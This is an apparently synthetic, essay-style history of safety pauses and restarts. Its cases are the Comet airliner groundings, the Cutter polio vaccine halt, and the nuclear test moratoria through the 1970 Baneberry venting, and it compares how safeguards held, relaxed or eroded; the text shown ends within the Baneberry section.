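# What happened to safeguards when paused technologies were restarted

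## What counts as a safety pause, and how to tell whether safeguards held

A safety pause is a halt to the use, sale or development of a technology that people have come to think dangerous, meant to end once they have learned or fixed something. Governments, firms and scientists have called such halts for airliners, reactors, medicines, weapons tests and laboratory experiments, and in the 2020s for AI systems. Scholars have rarely compared them. The legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016) reviewed the earlier literature in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* and found mostly accounts of single cases and no study that drew on more than two.

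### Pauses, moratoria and restart conditions

Suppose a lift door in a block of flats closes on a tenant's arm, and the manager switches the lift off until an engineer has fitted a new door sensor and the sensor has passed a test. Switching the lift off is the pause. The new sensor and the passed test are the restart condition, which is whatever someone has to show or change before the activity can resume. If the manager then orders a monthly door test, that test is a safeguard, which is a rule, test, design change or inspection intended to reduce the hazard that caused the pause. If the city stops every lift in town, that is a moratorium, a pause for a whole class of activity.

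The engineer also has to consider the root cause, which is the fault that actually caused the accident, not just one that could have. A worn sensor or bad wiring could have made the door close on the tenant, and replacing the sensor wouldn't fix the wiring.

Herzog and Parson place moratoria between consent and prohibition. A moratorium can end in a ban, or in resumption with or without controls. Whoever sets one up must specify its scope, who adopts it, who must obey it, and what will end it. It can end on a set date, after an outside event or by a vote, and not all of these conditions concern safety. A moratorium that lapses after ten years, for example, ends without anyone having to show anything about the hazard.

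Real halts are often vaguer still. In 1999 twelve European Union member states, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend new authorisations of genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules. The first approval under the new procedures came in April 2004. Officially, the EU held that no moratorium had ever existed. Herzog and Parson think the halt did little to settle the argument about risk partly because nobody had acknowledged it as a suspension with that purpose.

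The opposite problem is a ban presented as a pause. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US commission then considering human cloning, Cook-Deegan distinguishes true pauses from "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His example is the US Congress's repeated halts to federal funding for research on fetuses and embryos. These were formally temporary because the laws that imposed them came up for renewal, but he believes Congress intended them to be permanent.

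### Three kinds of moratorium

Herzog and Parson worked from twelve cases, seven in international diplomacy and five in science and technology. They sorted them by purpose.

A risk-management moratorium gives people time to assess and control a poorly understood hazard. Its supporters believe that the harm could be severe, that existing controls are inadequate, and that continuing will make matters worse, usually because the activity is growing fast. The only two pure examples among the twelve are the moratoria on research with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) and on research that alters viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous.

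In a principled-conflict moratorium, one side thinks the activity is wrong whatever its risks. Fetal research is the only pure case. In a bargaining moratorium, parties who know their own interests well agree to hold off from some tempting act while they negotiate, as states did with territorial claims in Antarctica and with nuclear tests. The remaining five cases mix these purposes. Commercial whaling is one of them. The scientific committee advising governments reported repeatedly that hunters could take some species without risk of extinction, but opponents attacked the committee's methods, and the strong evidence brought the two sides no closer to agreement.

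Risk-management moratoria matter most for understanding what happens to safeguards, because they are the only kind whose restart condition is mainly about the hazard. No laboratory precaution will satisfy someone who objects to the research itself. A state that stopped testing weapons to help treaty talks can resume for reasons unrelated to fallout, although test halts still provide a good deal of evidence about how rivals behave when they stop together.

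Even a halt motivated by sincere concern about risk can serve other ends. Herzog and Parson point out that the people who carry out an activity may back a moratorium to calm the public and head off harsher rules from outside. They conclude that the conditions for ending a moratorium have to be strict enough for others to trust the result. They argue that in the virus case the first risk assessment and controls looked so permissive that outside opposition grew.

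### The clinical moratorium

Surgeons have long paused procedures without any formal decision. The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian of science Judith Swazey began studying organ transplantation in 1968, when surgeons around the world performed over a hundred human heart transplants. The monthly number plunged at the end of that year and stayed low through 1969 and 1970. *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty* (Fox, 1980) recounts how this drop led them to the idea of the "clinical moratorium", a temporary stop or marked slowdown in the use of a still-experimental treatment on patients. A moratorium can last weeks or years, and the pressure for it may come from the physicians themselves, their colleagues, their hospital, or patients and their families.

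The 1968 pause happened because few heart transplant patients survived. In a discussion that MDedge published, the physician James Young recalled that *Life* magazine had counted 102 heart transplants by 1970, with perhaps two or three of the patients still alive. *Follow Your Heart* recounts that a run of failures beginning in 1968 also led to a moratorium in Britain. The country's first successful heart transplant came only in July 1979, when Terence English operated on a patient who lived more than five years.

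Swazey and Fox had earlier used mitral valve surgery as their case study. The mitral valve sits between the two left chambers of the heart, and rheumatic disease can narrow it. *Closed Mitral Valvotomy* (Bortolotti, Vendramin and colleagues, 2023) begins its history with Elliott Cutler in Boston, who in May 1923 pushed a knife blindly through the heart wall of a 12-year-old girl and cut the valve open. She lived another four and a half years. Others who had the same operation died within days because the knife had cut the valve's leaflets and left it leaking massively. *The History of Anesthesiology* puts early mortality at 90 percent for the dozen or so valve operations that Cutler and a colleague reported in 1929.

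In London in 1925, Henry Souttar widened a valve with his finger. Bortolotti and colleagues list no further milestone in treatment until 1948, when Charles Bailey and, six days later, Dwight Harken operated again. Bailey's idea was to separate the leaflets along the lines where disease had fused them, which opened the valve without making it leak. Hospital mortality was 8 percent in a series of 200 patients operated on from the right side of the chest, and under 4 percent in a series of 3,724 published in 1983. By 1955 Harken alone had operated on more than 1,000 patients, according to the surgeon Francis Moore's memoir, *A Miracle and a Privilege* (1995).

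Nobody seems to have written down a condition for restarting. Surgeons resumed when one of them had an answer to the root cause, the leak created by the incision. Later clinical halts were more formal, and the strictness of supervision did not always match the results. Swazey, Watkins and Fox (1986), in *Assessing the Artificial Heart*, judged the outcomes of the first artificial hearts very similar to those of many other new treatments at the same stage, yet permanent implants drew unusually exhaustive and restrictive regulation.

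### Who stops and who carries on

An actor loses most from a pause when its rivals continue. It gives up customers, patents or scientific priority, and the hazard persists elsewhere. Herzog and Parson therefore think that individual decisions to slow down achieve little when an activity is expanding quickly, and that only a collective suspension allows time to assess the risk. The activity can also move beyond the reach of safeguards, as Cook-Deegan describes. After the US government stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation, private clinics kept going outside the federal rules on human subjects. Congress's technology assessors concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field.

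If all rivals stop together, none should fall behind. A voluntary agreement relies on peer pressure, but funders can add financial pressure and regulators can add legal pressure. The agreement is harder to maintain when rivals have more to gain by breaking it. Cook-Deegan compares this to a motor race, where drivers will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but may not accept a permanent limit on their engines.

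How collective a halt is also depends on the area considered. The Scottish Government asked hospitals across Scotland to consider suspending synthetic mesh operations for incontinence and prolapse, and many people took the request for a ban. The UK government made no such request. *How to deal with a temporary suspension and restarting your trial* describes the effect on one clinical trial, whose sponsor stopped recruiting at three Scottish sites while recruitment continued in the rest of the UK.

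When a regulator halts only one product, as the British government did with the Comet airliner in 1954, the maker loses ground to competitors during the halt. It therefore has a strong incentive to seek a restart condition it can meet quickly. It also usually knows more about the product than the regulator does, which helps it argue over what that condition should be. Delegated oversight, in which a regulator lets a firm carry out some of its own official safety checks, gives the maker even more influence.

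### Measuring whether a safeguard held

Once the technology is back, we can look at the written rule, what people did, and the harm that followed. For the lift, these are the building's requirement of a monthly door test, the engineer's logbook, and the number of injured tenants. One can suggest that the safeguards held while another suggests that they didn't.

The written rule is usually the easiest part of a safeguard to trace, but the least informative on its own. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox from a research laboratory on the floor below her darkroom and died. Fox notes that the laboratory did not meet the recommended precautions for dangerous pathogens. A year earlier, researchers in San Francisco had broken the American recombinant DNA rules by cloning a gene in a carrier molecule that still lacked final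 certification. No harm was reported, so anyone judging by harm alone would have concluded that the safeguard had held.

How much we can learn from counting harms depends on how often they occur. A dozen patients were enough to show that Cutler's knife was unsafe, but a period without accidents is much weaker evidence when disasters are rare. If a technology goes through *n* independent uses without an accident, the true accident rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. A hundred flights without a crash are therefore compatible with a crash rate as high as about one in 33. With reactors or pathogen laboratories, where a serious accident may happen only once in decades, the operators' conduct is the better early signal, because skipped inspections can show up years before anyone gets hurt.

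### Relaxation and erosion

Safeguards rarely stay as they were on the day of the restart. Relaxation is an open decision to loosen a safeguard because new evidence shows the risk is lower than people feared. Erosion is the weakening of a safeguard through pressure, cost or neglect, without such evidence.

Suppose that after five years the lift gets a door test once a year instead of once a month. The engineer may have run a batch of sensors until they failed and found that they last a decade, or the manager may have wanted to save money. A tenant sees the same annual visit in either case, and will probably hear the same justification, that nothing has gone wrong. That justification is weak, because the monthly tests may be the reason nothing went wrong.

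The best evidence that a safeguard was relaxed rather than eroded is a finding about the hazard that came before the decision to loosen, preferably from a test that could have gone the other way, run by people with no stake in the answer. Relaxation should also leave a dated decision with reasons and a name attached. Erosion is more likely to leave gaps in the logbook, or exceptions that have become routine although the text of the rule hasn't changed. People who loosened a rule because of evidence should also be willing to tighten it if later evidence is bad. Herzog and Parson treat recombinant DNA as a case of relaxation, in which the authorities later eased cautious early guidelines without mishap.

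Some cases are hard to classify because cost pressure and real evidence both favor relaxing a safeguard. The judgment then depends on whether the evidence alone would have justified the change, which outsiders often cannot determine. Keeping a rule unchanged can also be risky. Cook-Deegan believes that scientists would have breached the recombinant DNA guidelines more often if the guidelines had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect. If he is right, a regulator who refuses to relax a rule that the evidence no longer supports may find that more people break it.

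### Limits of the record

Few restarts are well documented. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015), the law professor Hank Greely examined halts that scientists impose on themselves while they meet to work out rules, a model named after a 1975 conference in California. He distinguished these from halts imposed by governments, and concluded that a couple of examples were too few to show whether the method works. Herzog and Parson studied twelve cases, but included only those that had stirred significant debate and left an adequate literature. A firm that stops a product, fixes it and resumes within a fortnight leaves little for historians to study, so the famous cases probably include a disproportionate share of disasters and quarrels.

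A second bias runs in the opposite direction, because studies of restarts leave out technologies that never came back. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of technologies that states or inventors delayed or gave up, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas argues that people forget such cases because unbuilt technologies are mentioned only in passing, and because later observers assume they could never have worked. If the most hazardous technologies were also the most likely to stay stopped, those that restarted were easier than average to make safe, and their safeguards will look better than they would have if the others had restarted too. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Maas cautions that motives are difficult to untangle,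 and that many projects were abandoned because of cost, redundancy or political infighting rather than fear of what the technology might do.

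## The Comet airliner and the polio vaccine, 1954–1955

In January 1954 the British airline that flew the world's first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, took it out of service because one had broken up in the air. The airline resumed flights ten weeks later without knowing the cause, and another Comet broke up 16 days after that. In May 1955 the US government halted a national polio vaccination programme because one maker's vaccine was giving children polio. It restarted the programme in stages over the following weeks, once investigators had worked out most of what went wrong, and the outbreak did not recur.

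### Ten weeks on the ground

The Comet began carrying passengers for the state-owned British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the day, and at that height the pressure inside the cabin was up to 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than outside. Each flight applied this load to the cabin and then removed it. Metal can crack under a load that is applied and removed thousands of times, even if it could bear a much larger steady load. Engineers call this fatigue.

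De Havilland had pressurised two test sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure, when the rules required only about one and a third times, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), written by the judge Lord Cohen. The firm and its regulator both believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. In the summer of 1953, as officials were drafting fatigue tests for cabins, de Havilland applied the working pressure to the front section about 16,000 more times. By September the total had reached 18,000, and a crack then started at the corner of a window. The result looked reassuring because no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights by that summer, and the firm was planning for a life of 10,000.

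On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC suspended its Comet services and called a meeting for the next day. The meeting set up a committee under Charles Abell, the airline's deputy operations director for engineering, with members from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, to which the government had delegated most of its airworthiness work.

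The committee didn't know the cause, so it listed everything that might have brought the aircraft down and tried to deal with each item. It considered vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty powered controls, defective window panels, fatigue in the wing, and engine fire, which it thought most likely. BOAC and de Havilland then made many modifications, including fitting steel plate around the engines in case a turbine blade broke, although no blade in that type of engine had ever failed. The only measures against fatigue were one modification and two special inspections, all on the wing. Abell later explained that the committee thought the wing much more vulnerable than the cabin, because gusts load a wing far more often than flights load a cabin. De Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 cycles had shown the cabin was safe from fatigue.

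The restart therefore required engineers to finish the modifications and test-fly the aircraft, but not to explain the crash. BOAC's chairman wrote to the Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation on 19 February that, if no further clue to the cause emerged before the work was done, the airline would have taken every step it could. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, wrote that the modifications would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". An Indian court had blamed a storm for the loss of a Comet near Calcutta in May 1953, but the Air Safety Board, a purely advisory body, could not rule out that the Calcutta and Elba crashes shared some other cause. It still saw no justification for special restrictions. The minister had never revoked the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, so the aircraft did not need a new one.

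These opinions were less independent than they looked. Aircraft makers, airlines and aviation insurers each held four of the eighteen seats on the Air Registration Board. Brabazon also sat on the Air Safety Board, as did Arnold Hall, the scientist who soon had to investigate what everyone had missed.

Meanwhile, the navy was still raising wreckage. The engines reached de Havilland's works only two days before flights resumed, and the front of the cabin reached investigators three weeks after flights resumed. Cohen noted that the navy recovered far more of the aircraft than anyone had expected in March. Those low expectations help explain why officials saw so little to gain by waiting.

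Flights resumed on 23 March with a service to Johannesburg carrying 36 passengers, as The Press reported in *Comet Flights Resume* (1954). On 8 April a Comet on charter to South African Airways left Rome for Cairo and broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. According to the Aviation Safety Network, engineers had given this aircraft special checks and modifications after Elba, and on 15 February its cabin had passed a test at 11 pounds per square inch, a third above the working pressure. BOAC stopped all Comet flights again, and by 12 April the minister had withdrawn the certificate.

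### The tank at Farnborough

The Minister of Supply gave the whole problem to Hall, who directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough. Both aircraft had broken up near the top of the climb out of Rome, which was hard to attribute to chance, and the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many other possible causes. On 18 April Hall decided to test a complete cabin for fatigue.

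The team put the cabin of a used Comet in a tank and filled both with water at the same time, so that the water's weight would not distort the structure. They then pumped extra water into the cabin and let it out again, once for each simulated flight, and bent the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because it hardly compresses and so releases little energy when a structure gives way. With compressed air, a bursting cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. After roughly every 1,000 simulated flights, they raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch, the test that the Naples aircraft had passed.

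The aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights before it went into the tank. After 1,830 more in the water, the cabin split open from the corner of a window. The total of 3,060 was less than a third of the planned life. Because the tank test left out engine vibration and other sources of wear, Hall's head of structures put the equivalent life in service at about 2,500 flights. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 and the Naples aircraft 900. These three lives varied by a little over three to one, which is within the spread of at least nine to one seen in the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures when stress is high.

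Strain gauges then showed why the life was so short. At normal cabin pressure the stress at the edge of the window corner was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch, and the metal broke at about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin, and cracks start where the stress is highest.

De Havilland had reached 18,000 cycles in a fatigue test on a section it had earlier pumped up to twice the working pressure. The overload had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which lowered the stress there when normal pressure was applied again. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, identifies using the same section for both tests as the crucial mistake. The strength test had made the specimen more resistant to fatigue, and no Comet in service had been overloaded in the same way.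 Even without the overload, one specimen would have been weak evidence. If it was among the strongest and lives varied by nine to one, the weakest cabins would have lasted about 2,000 flights.

The tank test proved only that fatigue was possible. To find out whether it had happened at Elba, Hall's team dropped wooden models that broke up in mid-air, compared how the pieces fell with the wreckage, and had boats trawl a wider area back towards Rome. In August they received a piece of the cabin roof with two aerial windows, and found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near a window corner. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, still had doubts. He thought that if 3,000 flights was a fair average life, two aircraft were unlikely to both fail at around 1,000. But he could not name a cause that Hall had overlooked, and Cohen accepted fatigue as the cause at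 Elba. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so Cohen would say only that fatigue was a possible cause of that crash.

Cohen blamed nobody for the March restart. Airlines did not normally ground a whole aircraft type after one unexplained accident, and the experts had dealt with everything they then considered dangerous. That seems fair to the people involved, but fixing every suspected fault works only if the real one is among them, and a misleading test had led the experts to rule out cabin fatigue.

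### What rivals gained and what designers changed

It is hard to tell how much money influenced the decision to resume. Cohen recorded no suggestion that anyone had wilfully taken unnecessary risks, but the airline that was losing revenue chaired the committee that decided what needed fixing. Figures from the second grounding give an idea of the sums involved. TIME reported in the spring of 1954 that BOAC had closed its South American routes, losing $280,000 a week in fares, and was trying to borrow piston-engined aircraft. De Havilland had orders for 33 Comet IIs and 11 of the larger Comet III, together worth $71 million, and suspended work on both. Three of the Comet IIIs were for Pan American, the only US airline that had ever ordered a foreign aircraft.

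A de Havilland executive told the magazine that the firm would lose four to six months even if it found the cause the next day. The Comet returned to airline service four years later, in 1958, as a new version, the Comet 4. Boeing's 707 entered service the same year. TIME had judged in 1954 that the worst of the pressure on American makers was over. Boeing was about to fly its first jet transport, and Douglas had a design past the blueprint stage. Both could finish their aircraft without losing orders to a British jet, and could read Cohen's findings for free.

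Boeing also used a different design principle. According to the FAA, de Havilland designed for "safe life", which means estimating how long a part will last and repairing or replacing it before then. Boeing and others designed their aircraft to be "fail-safe", so that if one part cracks, other parts carry its load and the structure stops the crack from spreading. Fail-safe aircraft can be heavier and more complex, but they depend less on predicting a part's lifetime correctly.

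For the second restart, de Havilland had to redesign the aircraft and persuade the Air Registration Board to recommend a new certificate. The firm promised to use thicker skin, strengthen and redesign the windows, and test a complete fuselage under repeated loads. Hall considered these changes slight. According to *Return of Comets* (The Press, 1954), he testified that the Comet was a safe and well-made aircraft, and that he would now sacrifice one complete aircraft of every new design to fatigue tests. The board wanted at least two airframes of each prototype, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. In July 1956, British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests, which prevented a repeat of the 1953 error.

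Cohen left alone the system in which De Havilland's own inspectors checked the building of its aircraft under the Air Registration Board's supervision. Some critics wanted inspectors who answered directly to the board, or a second set alongside the firm's. Cohen replied that duplication had its own dangers and that makers had to feel responsible for their product. Such delegated oversight came under far heavier criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

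### Live virus in the Salk vaccine

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine consisted of poliovirus treated with formaldehyde so that it could no longer infect anyone but still prompted the body to make antibodies. In 1954 a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, organised a large field trial. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) describes the trial's safeguard, which required the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control each to test every batch. Two of the first six batches failed in the government laboratory and two more failed the maker's own tests, so the organisers delayed the trial by four weeks.

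The safeguard was much weaker by the time the vaccine went on sale. On 12 April 1955, the day the successful trial results came out, the government licensed six manufacturers. The government released most batches after reading the makers' records. Its laboratory had finished testing about half of them for live virus in cell cultures, and only six in monkeys. The trial had used only batches from two firms, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, that had passed all three sets of tests, so its good results were weak evidence about batches from other firms that had skipped some of those tests.

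Five companies released several million doses of polio vaccine (Offit, 2005, *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*). On 25 April the Public Health Service heard about a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after an injection of vaccine from Cutter Laboratories of California. The next day it received reports of five more cases from California. On 27 April the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the firm notified all its distributors within an hour.

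The government by now knew much more than the Abell committee ever had, because it could compare five makers' vaccines that were in use at the same time. By late May it had counted 69 polio cases among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine (17 per 100,000) and 44 among nearly 5 million who had received the other four firms' vaccines (fewer than 1 per 100,000). Paralysis began in the injected limb in 43 of 55 paralysed Cutter patients with complete records, and monkeys injected with live virus showed a similar pattern. Parents, brothers and sisters of vaccinated children also fell ill. Neal Nathanson, who worked on the investigation, recalls in *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* that the team traced the source to two lots of Cutter vaccine.

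Later estimates of the toll are higher and don't all count the same thing. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed more than 250 cases of polio to Cutter's vaccine, many of them paralytic. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports 120,000 children injected with live virus, 70,000 mild infections, 200 permanent disabilities and ten deaths. The 70,000 must be largely an estimate, since most mild infections would never have been diagnosed as polio.

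### Clearing the makers

At first only Cutter had to stop. Advisers meeting on 29 and 30 April judged that vaccination with the other firms' products could continue, though the government laboratory stopped approving new batches. On 5 and 6 May the makers gave a smaller group data on all their production, including batches they had thrown away. The makers normally submitted records only for the batches they wanted to sell, so officials had never seen how often the process failed. The full data showed that tests in cell cultures quite often found live virus after the formaldehyde should have inactivated it. On 7 May Scheele recommended suspending all polio vaccination.

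The root cause was thus partly industry-wide. Makers and officials had assumed that the formaldehyde treatment would reliably leave a wide margin of safety, and had designed the final tests as a backstop. Treanor (2006), reviewing Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, likewise lists the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the inactivation process as one of several causes. The final tests could easily miss virus at low concentrations. If a batch held one infectious particle per thousand one-cubic-centimetre doses, a test on 60 cubic centimetres would miss the virus about 94 percent of the time, while 400,000 doses would contain some 400 infectious particles.

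Scheele sent a team of scientists to inspect the plants in the order the firms had started making the vaccine. Parke Davis came first, and officials cleared most of its existing stock on 13 May, six days into the halt. They cleared Lilly's on 15 May and ordered one Parke Davis batch withdrawn. The inspectors then visited Wyeth and Pitman-Moore and found their techniques excellent, but officials held back those firms' vaccine until they had compared the data from all the plants. There had been 11 polio cases among children given Wyeth's vaccine at school clinics, when about two would have been normal. The numbers were too small to show whether the vaccine was responsible, and Wyeth withdrew what remained of one suspect batch.

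All six manufacturers accepted revised rules on 27 May, and on 1 June the government announced the first clearances for Wyeth and Pitman-Moore. The new rules required uniform sampling and more tests at two critical points in production, including a test for live virus in the finished containers. Later revisions added a second filtration to remove clumps of material that could shield virus from the formaldehyde. Government scientists began working in all six plants as technical aides. On 9 June, a separate Division of Biologics Standards, with more staff and better facilities, replaced the small laboratory that had approved the vaccine.

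The halt left unvaccinated children with no substitute for the vaccine as the summer polio season began, whereas Comet passengers could take a slower aircraft. TIME's *Cutter Verdict* reported that 6.5 million children had received the vaccine by then, out of a planned 20 million.

### Two restarts compared

Officials restarted polio vaccination with incomplete knowledge. When they cleared Parke Davis and Lilly, they had not yet revised the rules, and in June the Public Health Service still could not say how long to watch a cell culture before trusting a negative result. But they knew what the hazard was and had a test that could detect it at least some of the time. They could also expect to notice a mistake quickly, because a new national surveillance unit was investigating every reported polio case and sending the Surgeon General daily figures. Nobody had an equivalent for the Comet. Inspectors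 were not looking for cracks at the window corners, so the first sign of failure after flights resumed was a second crash.

Who made the decisions probably mattered too. In Britain the minister relied on work led by the airline and the manufacturer, and on advice from boards with overlapping members. Scheele relied mainly on government and university scientists, who questioned the manufacturers and visited their plants. His advisers were not fully independent, since Salk sat on the permanent committee that advised on releasing his vaccine, but no company was in charge of deciding what was wrong with its own product.

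At first, competing vaccine makers faced slightly different standards. Parke Davis and Lilly could sell existing stock about two weeks before Wyeth and Pitman-Moore, based on an inspection and a review of their records. The advantage was small because little of the cleared vaccine remained unused. From the end of May, the same rules applied to all six makers. Unequal treatment was hardly an issue while the Comet was grounded, because no other jet airliner was in service. The tests that followed applied to every new pressurised airliner seeking British certification, so de Havilland's British competitors had to meet them too.

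Another Comet crashed 16 days after the aircraft returned to service with the modifications of March 1954. The fatigue tests that replaced those modifications as a safeguard have remained in use, and regulators have built on them. Today's "damage tolerance" standards combine safe life with fail-safe design, and require an aircraft to stay safe with certain cracks or failures until the next scheduled inspection. These standards came too late to prevent some fatigue accidents. A Boeing 707 lost part of its tail in 1977, and in 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost 18 feet of its upper fuselage in flight because of undetected fatigue and failed bonding.

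The polio rules applied to Salk's vaccine until Albert Sabin's live-virus vaccine largely displaced it in the United States in the early 1960s. They were aimed at live poliovirus, and a monkey virus called SV40 contaminated some batches for years before anyone discovered it. In 1972 the government moved the larger regulator's work to the Food and Drug Administration, which still licenses vaccines. The case against Cutter opened in November 1957, and the firm had to pay compensation although it had not been found negligent (Offit, 2006, *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine*). From then on a vaccine maker could meet every official requirement and still be liable for harm its product caused.

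## Nuclear weapons tests: the halts of 1958 and 1970

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they tried to negotiate a permanent ban. They failed, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union and then the United States resumed testing at a faster rate than before. In December 1970 an American underground test released a large radioactive cloud, and the US government halted its tests for about six months. After that halt, leaks from American tests fell to a small fraction of what they had been, although the arms race continued.

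### A halt without a signed text

Radioactive fallout became a worldwide issue in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, codenamed Bravo, exploded with two and a half times the expected force. The fallout gave 23 Japanese fishermen radiation sickness, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. It also cites a 2001 US government study, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the decade's tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

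Health was only one reason for a halt. President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he saw a halt as a way to change that. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, wanted to continue testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests unilaterally, which put Washington under great pressure to follow.

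That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October, and the United States carried out 13 tests in the week before it stopped.

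*The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, recounts that the halt rested on separate public statements by Eisenhower and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev. They had not agreed on a notice period or a condition for restarting. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give warning before testing. The Soviet Union promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, and France tested its first bombs during the halt.

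The negotiators got stuck on inspections. American officials usually asked for about 20 visits a year to Soviet territory to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or bombs, and the Soviet side usually offered three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The two sides came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but lost the chance after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane on 1 May. Khrushchev, under pressure from his own military, resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet series included the largest nuclear explosions ever. Kennedy, by then the US president, ordered underground tests within about two weeks and atmospheric ones the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

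### Fallout protection after the restart

Neither government had to show anything about fallout before it resumed testing, because the halt had been a bargaining move in negotiations that failed. The Americans put almost all their Nevada tests underground and moved the atmospheric ones to the Pacific. But the underground tests leaked badly, and the Americans had learned less about stopping leaks than they could have during nearly three years without testing.

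American weapons testers first tried to seal a nuclear explosion completely underground in September 1957. From that test they derived a rule for how deep to bury a bomb, which was 300 feet multiplied by the cube root of its yield in kilotons. An eight-kiloton bomb would go 600 feet down. On 30 October 1958, the day before the Geneva talks opened, they fired a shot at exactly the depth the rule gave, and it vented. They then added a margin of a few hundred feet.

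The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Caging the Dragon* (1995) is a book of interviews with the people who worked on containment. In it, Robert Brownlee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, says that a handful of colleagues secretly set off devices in holes near the laboratory during the halt. The devices released little more energy than the chemical explosive in them. The tests showed how the material filling a hole behaves after a blast, and by 1961 the group was convinced that 400 feet times the cube root of the yield was a conservative depth. Few other people knew about this work. To keep the testing staff from leaving, managers had let most of them choose other projects, and Brownlee says that little of what they had learned about containment in 1957 and 1958 carried over to 1961. The physicist Louis Wouters recalls that staff at the rival laboratory in Livermore finished only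 about half of the planned work on old test data.

In 1962 an underground test called Des Moines released 11 million curies of radioactivity, slightly more than a one-kiloton bomb would release above ground. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) Two other tests that year released 1.9 million curies each. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the Office of Technology Assessment's chapter on leaks, notes that these amounts were small compared with the releases from atmospheric tests at the time.

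### The treaty of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides wanted an agreement more than before, but they still couldn't agree on inspections. They therefore banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allowed them underground, provided that no "radioactive debris" turned up outside the testing country's borders.

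The three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine.

Underground tests still leaked. In April 1966, gas from an American test drifted towards the Midwest, and officials had a herd of Nevada dairy cows taken off pasture, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a collection of declassified documents. The treaty's negotiators had never discussed what "debris" meant. The Soviet government took it to mean only particles, while the American government included gases.

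### What went wrong at Baneberry

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it and forms a cavity full of hot, high-pressure steam. The shock wave pushes the surrounding rock outwards, and when the rock springs back it locks into a tight shell around the cavity, much as the stones of an arch hold each other up. The shell squeezes cracks shut. The steam later condenses, and pores in the rock soak up much of the remaining gas. The rock needs very little strength to hold the shell, but a few materials, such as water-soaked clay, are too weak.

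On 18 December 1970 testers in Nevada fired a ten-kiloton device called Baneberry at a depth of 278 metres. The technical report *Calculational examination of the Baneberry event* describes how the shock opened a fissure near the point directly above the device, letting gas and debris escape. The cloud rose to 8,000 feet. An error by the test controller delayed the warning to a camp housing hundreds of workers, and 86 people needed decontamination. Canadian authorities later detected particles in Canada. About 6 percent of the radioactivity from the explosion escaped, compared with an estimated 10 percent if the hole had been open.

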